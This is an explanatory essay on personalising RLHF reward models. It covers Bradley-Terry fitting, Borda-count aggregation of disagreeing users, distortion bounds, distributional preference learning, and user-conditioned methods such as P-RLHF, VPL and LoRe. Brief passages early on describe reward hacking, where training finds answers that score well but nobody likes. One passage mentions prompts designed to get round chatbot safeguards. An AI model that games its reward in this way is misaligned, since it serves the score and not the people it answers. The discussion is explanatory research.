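# Personalising RLHF with learned user summaries

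## What does a reward model do, and what does it assume about people?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, helpfulness or the right amount of detail. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its scores then guide the training of the language model. The reward model usually gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. Personalised RLHF also gives the reward model a description of the user, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another.

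*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. RLHF is part of preference fine-tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. No program can check whether a reply to an anxious person was warm enough, so to train qualities like warmth, developers still need a model of what people prefer.

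### From choices to a trained assistant

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out the procedure in three steps, for a model that summarised Reddit posts:

1. People see candidate outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model to those choices.
3. Developers train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

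In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied the same steps to requests of every kind. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and, to collect comparisons faster, had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. For the reward model, they took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and this helps explain why the method spread.

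The last step needs a brake. In the standard objective, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, the language model maximises

average of r(prompt, answer) − λ × KL(current model, starting model)

where r is the reward model's score, KL is a measure of how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those it started with, and λ sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Without restraint, training can find answers that score very well and that nobody likes, a failure known as reward hacking.

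### How choices become scores

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Every item has a strength, a positive number p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, the formula becomes

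P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is short for the score of answer A to a given prompt. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives close to 100%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own, and no point on the scale marks an answer as "good enough".

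Developers fit the reward model by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the choices people made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the recorded pairs. The loss is small where the model gave a high probability to the answer that the person chose, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the wrong one.

For example, if answer A scores 1.35 and answer B scores 0.50, the difference is 0.85. Since e^(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1 / (1 + 0.43) is about 0.70, the model predicts a 70% chance that a person will choose A. The loss is 0.36 if the next person chooses A and 1.21 if they choose B.

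Suppose ten people have compared these two answers, and seven chose A. When the model predicts a 70% chance of A, each choice of A raises the difference in proportion to the model's error, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and each choice of B lowers it in proportion to 0.70. These changes cancel because 7 × 0.30 = 3 × 0.70. With only this pair to fit, training therefore settles at a difference of 0.85, where the model's prediction matches the share of people who chose A.

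### Where the person drops out

Two very different groups could have cast that vote. In one, all ten people are similar and fairly undecided, and each would pick A about seven times in ten. In the other, seven people always want A, which is brisk, and three always want B, which is gentle. Both groups produce the same recorded choices, and therefore the same fitted difference in reward.

The reward model cannot separate these groups because its score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging. The Bradley-Terry model treats choices as a noisy reflection of the answers' underlying strengths, so it can count the three votes for B only as noise around a shared preference for A, even if those three people would choose B every time. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* that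 this approach assumes all users share the same reward function. They note that when users' preferences conflict, the fitted model may ignore the minority or be inaccurate for everyone.

Disagreement of this size is common. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers, trained them and gave them detailed instructions, but two labellers still agreed only about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably came from carelessness or from pairs of similar quality, and some probably came from real differences in taste. These were hard to tell apart because most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that no one can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. As one way forward, they suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

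Doing without a separate reward model does not remove the assumption. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on people's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that DPO inherits the same problem because it still contains an implicit reward and has no theory of "whose preferences count". More broadly, the survey argues that Bradley-Terry fitting can act as a hidden social welfare function (a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking) that nobody deliberately chose.

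### Putting the person back

In notation, the remedy is small. A user-conditioned reward model receives a description of the user, z, along with the prompt and the answer:

P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

If z distinguishes the seven people who always want the brisk answer from the three who always want the gentle one, the model can learn a reward difference of +3 for the seven and −3 for the three. It then assigns a probability of about 95% to the choice each person actually makes, and the average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.05. For the ten undecided people, z doesn't help, because 70% is already the best available forecast for each of them. Personalising a reward model therefore helps only with disagreement between people, not with inconsistency in one person's choices.

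The description also has to change the difference between the two answers' scores. If z only describes someone as a harsh judge of everything, both scores drop by the same amount, and the difference doesn't change.

The simplest choice for z, as Nam and colleagues explain, is an identifier for a user or a group of users. Most datasets have no such identifiers, partly for privacy reasons, and a model that has learned about users by their identifiers has no information about a new user. Researchers therefore usually start from the user context, which is the raw material about a person, such as past conversations and choices. They can give the reward model this material unchanged, or compress it into a list of numbers or into text.

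Known users are people whose data were in the training set, and new users are people whose data were not. A system can do well on a fresh conversation with a known user and still fail with a new one, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of user it describes. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and a range of language models. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of these users and tested separately on 308 others.

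This is part of a wider aim, which researchers call pluralistic alignment, of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three forms it could take. An "Overton" model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, a "steerable" model faithfully reflects a particular perspective, and a "distributional" model matches the spread of answers in some population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as steering towards the individual user's values.

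### What accuracy measures, and what it leaves out

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs kept out of training for which the model scores the user's chosen answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Their reward models reached 72.4% on labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6% on those who had not.

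Accuracy matters because the reward model's ranking determines which answers the third step makes more common. If it ranks the brisk answer above the gentle one for somebody who wants gentleness, training makes the assistant brisker with that person. Razin and colleagues add that lower accuracy makes training more vulnerable to reward hacking, since more of the ways to raise the score don't improve the answers.

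However, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained against it. They tested a range of reward models in a synthetic setting, and those of similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Razin and colleagues prove one reason for this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also needs gaps between them. A reward model that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 is perfectly accurate but provides almost no training signal, so a less accurate model with wider gaps can improve the assistant faster. Their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this.

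For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions, each with one answer written to meet the asker's own criteria and another written to avoid them. The best reward model they tried scored 75.94%, and they conclude that current models struggle with personal preferences. I'd be careful with that figure, because the main test withheld the user's profile.

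The models had no information about who was asking, so the result mostly measures how well general preferences predict an individual's. They predict them fairly well, partly because the two overlap. Human raters also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones), which may have made individual preferences easier to predict.

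A reward model's accuracy doesn't measure user satisfaction, because the model gets full credit for correctly ranking two poor answers even if the user likes neither. The person choosing is also often not the person who asked. The InstructGPT labellers, for example, judged answers to other people's prompts and had to infer what the writer had wanted. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could predict human ratings of personalised answers directly. Several small reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Strong general-purpose models did about as well when used as judges. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so inconsistent ratings may explain part of the low correlation. The paper concludes that the judge should ideally be the user for whom the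 system personalised the answer.

Even a good predictor of choices, then, is only a partial guide to whether people are happy with their assistant. But a reward model that has no information about the user cannot predict conflicting choices at all, and the practical problem is what to put in place of z. Nam and colleagues propose a user summary, in a method they call Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). A language model is trained to write a short text about the person from the user context, and the reward model takes that text as input when it scores an answer.

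## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

In the earlier example, 70% of people always choose the brisk answer, A, and 30% always choose the gentle one, B. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. This ranking is right for the 70% and wrong for the other 30%, so pairwise accuracy stays at 70% however much data developers add. With an even split, the gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and accuracy falls to chance, even though anyone who knew each person's preference could predict every choice.

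Reinforcement learning can make the imbalance much larger. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution of the training objective. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and λ is 1, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the odds of A over B become (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and the 30% who prefer B almost never see it.

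*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive. The obvious example is who is choosing. Other examples are passing moods, mistakes and, when developers pool data from raters who had different instructions, the instructions each rater was following. A single reward model has to combine all of this into one score per answer, and the paper's main theorem identifies the rule by which it does so.

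### How the scores rank many answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree, a single reward model's fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure taken from voting. They assume unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats an alternative, where the alternatives include the answer itself and a tie counts as one half.

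The proof uses the fact that, ignoring a small penalty on large scores, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate at the best fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

This isn't majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

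| | against A | against B | against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, a majority also prefer A to C, and everybody prefers B to C. A single reward model still gives B the highest score, because B always beats C. The fitted score for B is about 0.3 above A's, so the model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. Its accuracy on that pair is 40%, whereas always picking A would give 60%. A single reward model therefore doesn't always side with the majority or find the ranking with the highest pairwise accuracy.

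*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, describes the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, and notes that the rule ranks polarising answers lower. That may suit a developer who wants a single inoffensive voice. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the compromise has a lower average reward than the alternatives. Of three equally large groups, one strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary ranks first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival.

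The ranking also depends on which answers developers compare. In the A, B, C example, B wins because it does well against C. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, with A and B equally common, A would come first even though nobody had changed their mind. More data would not correct this. Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, after estimating how much different groups valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The groups' preferences came from real respondents, but the comparisons were simulated and used survey questions, so the 20% figure may not apply to chatbot answers.

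Raters can also exploit the rule. In the example, the 60% get B, their second choice. If slightly more than a third of them pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop below A's and the 60% would get A, their favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count, and that it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Contractors who judge answers to strangers' questions have little to gain from misreporting, but users have more to gain when their ratings shape an assistant they rely on.

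All of this describes an ideal fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that a real reward model is trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and has to generalise across prompts and answers, which obscures the rule. The theorem is best read as describing the direction in which the scores tend to move as more data is added.

### What a choice leaves out

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including this information lowers welfare by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) +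 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so users are better off on average if the chatbot includes it. But the answer with the grant information loses 80% of its comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than the answer without it. The comparison data would be the same if the gain were 1,000 units instead of 10.

The Borda count averages an answer's percentile in each person's own ranking, which is the share of alternatives the answer beats. Average welfare instead averages people's utilities for the answer. Percentiles stop at 100%, so under the Borda count a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. This limit can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

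The mismatch can also arise without a majority outvoting a minority that has more at stake. In another of their examples, answer *a* has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, answer *b* has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and answer *c* has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair. The reward model still ranks *b* above *a*, with Borda counts of 0.60 for *b* and 0.57 for *a*.

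The reward model's ranking does match average welfare under certain conditions. Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average over everybody plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rankings agree if the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution, as long as small differences between them are possible. Careless clicking might come close to meeting these conditions, since it affects every answer in much the same way. Differences in taste usually violate them. In the Pell Grant case, people differ far more over the grant information than over ordinary advice, so the deviations don't follow the same distribution. They also aren't independent, because someone who loves brisk answers will tend to dislike gentle ones.

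Outside such cases, a better training method would not solve the problem. The paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof needs only two answers and two equal groups:

- In one world, *a* is worth 0 to everybody, and *b* is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. The average for *b* is +1, so *b* is better.
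- In another world, *a* is again worth 0, and *b* is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half. The average for *b* is −1, so *a* is better.

Both worlds produce a 50/50 split. An algorithm that receives only the choices must give the same output in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The proof assumes that people always choose the answer they value more, but Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness, including those whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

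### Predicting a spread of scores

Developers may at least want to know where hidden context matters. For this purpose Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer in place of a single number. In one version it outputs a centre μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

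where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Wider spreads push the prediction towards 50%. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both use the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary training.

It takes many pairs to distinguish a wide spread in how people value an answer from a small difference in quality between two answers. An answer that people value very differently will beat some excellent answers and lose to some poor ones more often than its average value would suggest. In a synthetic test, some answers were worth the same to everyone, and others were worth either a great deal or nothing, with equal probability. The ordinary reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count, and DPL gave wide spreads to the answers whose value varied.

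To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they use r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The model attributes the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest answer and others chose the less harmful one. One version of DPL had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they pooled the data and withheld the raters' objective. For the version with ten fixed scores, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions differ this much on the same data, an r² is meaningful only when compared with others from the same version.

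The researchers had to strengthen the conflict to get a clear test. In the original data, the harmlessness raters mostly saw prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the objective from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a large conflict between two known objectives, but it is weaker evidence that DPL would detect subtler differences in taste between people.

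The spread can also help make a reward model safer. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, the model became less likely to prefer harmful answers on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

However, DPL does not show who holds which view. Suppose half of all users like answers A and B and dislike C, and the other half feel the opposite way about all three. An assistant that gives A to one question and B to the next pleases the same half twice, while one that gives B and then C pleases each half once. DPL cannot distinguish these cases because it gives all three answers the same centre and spread. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, trace this to DPL modelling each answer separately, which loses what they call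 "persistent annotator identity". The formula above has the same gap because it treats a person's scores for A and B as independent draws.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this does no harm when the aim is only to flag risky answers. But it makes DPL unsuitable for personalisation, where one choice by a user has to help predict the next. Later experiments on personalised reward models therefore use DPL only as a baseline.

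### How far average welfare can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much people can lose when anonymous choices cannot identify the answer that is best on average. It uses a ratio from voting theory called distortion. A training method's distortion is the best average utility that any single policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A policy here is a language model's set of probabilities over answers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the best achievable average utility.

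In their model each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability sigmoid(β × (u(x) − u(y))). The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 1, even the strongest possible preference produces the matching choice only 73% of the time. At β = 5 it does so more than 99% of the time. If every person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

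(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5.

More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. When choices are very noisy, the probability that a person chooses x rises almost in proportion to how much more they value it than the alternative, so vote shares reflect the intensity of preferences as well as their direction. But a mild preference and an intense one produce almost the same votes when choices are nearly certain.

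An example with β = 5 shows how the loss arises. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer gives an average utility of 0.20, and each of the others gives 0.08. The special answer's win rate against each of the others is 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or almost exactly 50%, and the others split 50/50 among themselves. With every pair essentially tied, a training method can only pick at random, so if there are many answers it will usually miss the special one. People then get an average utility of 0.08, which is 40% of what the special answer would have given them.

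Standard RLHF does worse than this lower limit. Gölz and colleagues show that with no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β, which is twice the unavoidable amount, and at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In their construction, one answer dominates the comparison data, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. The reward model fits comparisons with that answer well but scores the other two answers wrongly, and the limit on movement restricts the choice to those two. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that trains the language model to do well in head-to-head comparisons with any other permitted policy, matches the lower limit in every setting they consider.

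These are worst cases that the researchers built to be difficult. The exponential result requires comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the two match. The results also don't measure how much welfare a deployed assistant loses. Average welfare is only one possible objective, and some others protect the people who fare worst.

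Distortion also leaves out the gain from personalising, because it compares a method with the best single policy. In the 70/30 example, suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. The best single policy always gives A and averages 0.7. RLHF with a small enough penalty nearly matches it, so its distortion is close to 1. An assistant that gave each person the answer they prefer would average 1.0.

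### Why one choice per person is too few

Several of these results depend on the comparisons being anonymous. They may not hold if developers know which choices came from the same person, even if they know nothing else about that person.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) starts from an even split on a single question. The split could come from people who are all undecided, from two camps with settled and opposite views, or from people who consider the answers equally good but have to pick one. These explanations call for different responses: averaging out the noise, personalising, or asking a further question. Anonymous choices between two options are consistent with all three explanations.

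Asking the same person twice separates settled disagreement from indecision. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average choice, with A counted as +1 and B as −1. They prove that

τ/2 = P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with themselves)

In a 70/30 split, two people picked at random disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If everyone is undecided and picks A 70% of the time, a person's two answers to the same question also differ 42% of the time, and τ is zero. If 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, each person's two answers always match, and τ is 0.84. The method needs the repeated answers to be independent, because undecided people who remember and repeat their first answer would appear to have firm preferences.

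Repeats can't distinguish a person who considers the answers equal and flips a coin from one who is undecided, so raters also need a "no preference" option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues likewise argue for three-way or otherwise richer feedback when groups with different preferences share a dataset. Saravanan and colleagues tested their approach only on synthetic data built to match the theory, where repeats and a "no preference" option identified the right response only when combined.

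Personalisation also requires knowing how a person's preferences are correlated, so that their choice on one question helps predict their choice on another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal these correlations in a standard model where utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose people split 50/50 on every pair among answers A, B and C. The pairwise data would be the same whether A and B are near-duplicates that appeal to the same people or all three answers appeal to people independently.

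Asking people to pick the best of three answers distinguishes the two cases. When A and B are near-duplicates, they split their supporters, so C wins about half the time and A and B about a quarter each, whereas three independent answers win a third each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover the whole pattern, and they report better personalised predictions on several real datasets.

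Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. They represent each answer as a list of numbers and each person as a list of weights, and a person's utility from an answer is the weighted sum of its numbers. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average weights, and so to choose the answer with the highest average utility. Finding how widely people differ takes two comparisons per person, which are even enough to recover the full distribution of preferences in the population.

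This is consistent with the impossibility results. Ge and colleagues assume that the researcher can choose any comparison from a rich enough set of answers and ask a large population new questions, and that a shared set of features links the answers. They also scale every person's weights to the same overall length, which removes the differences in intensity that the Pell Grant example depends on. Recovering the distribution of preferences also doesn't identify any one person's preferences, since two choices give only a rough estimate of them.

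Some datasets contain far more than two choices per person. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that 189 annotators labelled MultiPref, averaging 225 examples each, and that roughly 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2, averaging about 75 each. The data needed to distinguish people's preferences therefore sometimes exists at the time of collection, but most datasets leave out the identifiers that show which choices came from the same person.

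Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which choices came from the same person helps even a developer who wants one policy for everyone. With pairs of choices from the same person, the developer can estimate how much people differ on a question and partly correct DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on choices. With a label from every type of user on every pair of responses, the developer can recover the best policy for average welfare, but with more than three types, any direct method that does this must discard each pair on which the types disagree. In a test with three artificial user types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, reward models trained on anonymous choices agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on choices that all three types shared raised this to 93.9%.

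Discarding every comparison on which people disagree wastes data. As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a personalised reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and relabelling the data with the average. This requires reward models that can predict how each type of user would choose, even if the final assistant treats everyone alike.

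## How can a reward model be told whose preferences it is predicting?

Developers can replace the written summary with a user identifier, a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the user's past choices, a set of weights on qualities that everyone's rewards share, or the past choices themselves. These options need different data and differ most in how they treat a new user.

### User identifiers

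The simplest method numbers the known users and learns a vector for each number. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, built a method called P-RLHF on this idea. In one version, the vector for user i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

All users share the vector e_0, and each user i has their own offset o_i. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model, so each offset comes to encode information that helps predict that user's choices. In another version, a user's vector is a weighted combination of a few cluster centres, which needs less storage when there are many users. The system places the user's vector before the prompt, in the same numerical format as the words, so it works like a short phrase even though it doesn't correspond to actual words.

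Li and colleagues trained the language model directly, with a version of DPO, so their personalised reward is implicit. They tested it on ten annotators of Reddit summaries and assigned them artificial preferences, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because nothing is shorter than an empty summary. But a real person who likes short summaries wouldn't want an empty one, so personalised training, like ordinary RLHF, can take a preference further than the person meant.

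A new user's identifier doesn't show which known users they resemble, so P-RLHF falls back on the shared vector e_0. Part of the training loss uses the same choices with the identifiers removed, so that e_0 captures what people prefer overall. A new user therefore gets roughly what ordinary training would have given everyone.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on Reddit data with the same kind of length preferences, P-RLHF predicted about 91% of known users' choices but only 55% of new users', no better than ordinary DPO.

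### A vector inferred from choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the identifier with a vector that the system works out from a person's choices. Their method, VPL, borrows its structure from the variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that compresses data into a probability distribution over a short vector. With language models it works as follows:

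1. The system takes a few labelled pairs from one user, each with a prompt, two answers and the user's choice.
2. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and answer into numbers. An encoder combines these across all the pairs and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every dimension of z.
3. The system draws a random z from this distribution.
4. The reward model receives z along with a new prompt and answer, and outputs a score.

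Training updates the encoder and the reward model together to minimise

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β × KL(encoder's distribution, standard normal)

averaged over users and their choices. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second is a penalty for moving away from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension, and β sets its weight.

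For one dimension, the KL penalty equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 0.82 at μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. A precise description of a user therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. This discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. It also keeps all users' vectors in one region, so the reward model is more likely to give sensible scores for a vector it has never received.

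The only information VPL needs beyond what ordinary RLHF uses is which choices came from the same person, who can stay anonymous. A new user answers a few comparison questions, between two and eight in the language experiments, and the encoder computes a distribution from the answers without retraining. The distribution shows how uncertain the system still is, so developers can pick the questions that would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

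VPL also tolerates some mistakes in these answers. It still beat a single reward model when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of a user's labels at test time. When they flipped half, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than the single model.

Choices determine only differences in reward, and when scores are personalised, nothing makes those differences comparable between users. The model might learn a gap of 50 points for one person and half a point for another, so the first person's preferences could dominate when developers train one assistant on both. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing an answer's score with the average probability that this user would prefer it to other answers. This is the same kind of quantity as the Borda count, but for one person instead of a population.

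### When the model ignores the vector

The encoder can bring the KL penalty to zero by outputting the standard normal for every user, but z is then pure noise. The reward model learns to ignore z, and VPL becomes a single reward model for all users again. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested VPL with four simulated types of user, trying three values of β on each of two Llama 3 models. VPL collapsed every time, and its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a single reward model's. They suggest that the encoder has difficulty extracting a stable signal from long, noisy text, and that the reward model can fit the average preference without z because it already has the full prompt and answer. Collapse isn't inevitable, though. Poddar and colleagues had trained VPL with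 GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on similar data with four user types, and it beat the single model.

Kim and Kim compared working and collapsed encoders by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite preferences. In a working run, the encoder's mean for the imaginary user was approximately the original mean with its sign reversed. In a collapsed run, the two means were the same.

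Their own method applies this observation in training by penalising the encoder unless the two means point in opposite directions. Together with changes to how the system builds and uses z, this penalty prevented collapse in every setting they tried. Accuracy rose to about 62% with four types, but by only about one percentage point with two.

Several papers build on VPL or try to repair it. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, also uses the swapping rule. It then improves each user's vector with 100 further optimisation steps, keeping the model that reads the vector fixed, because one encoder for the whole population may describe some individuals badly. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts VPL to federated learning, in which the data stay with separate clients, and gives each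 client its own vector. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that in two simulated robotics environments, VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down.

### Weights on shared components

A reward model can also score each answer on several shared qualities and weight those scores differently for each user, as in the model of utility that Ge and colleagues used.

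For example, suppose there are two components, and that the first tends to favour brisk answers and the second gentle ones. The brisk answer, A, scores (2, −1) and the gentle answer, B, scores (1, 1). Two users with different weights then prefer different answers:

| User's weights | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 | 67% |
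| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.0 | 25% |

If the weights must add up to 1, the two answers tie when the first weight is 2/3. A user who chooses A gives some evidence that their first weight is above 2/3, and a pair with a different tie point would narrow the range further. A handful of choices can be enough because, with the components already in place, the system has to estimate only one number for this user, while an entire reward model has millions or billions of parameters.

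The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict how somebody will rate a film by assuming that a few hidden factors explain everyone's ratings. Possible prompts and answers can't be listed in a table as films can, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes the component scores from the text. A pretrained reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a learned linear map converts these into a small set of scores. Training fits the map and the known users' weights together, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Nobody names the components in advance, so they need not correspond to recognisable traits such as briskness. For a new user, LoRe freezes the map and fits only that user's weights.

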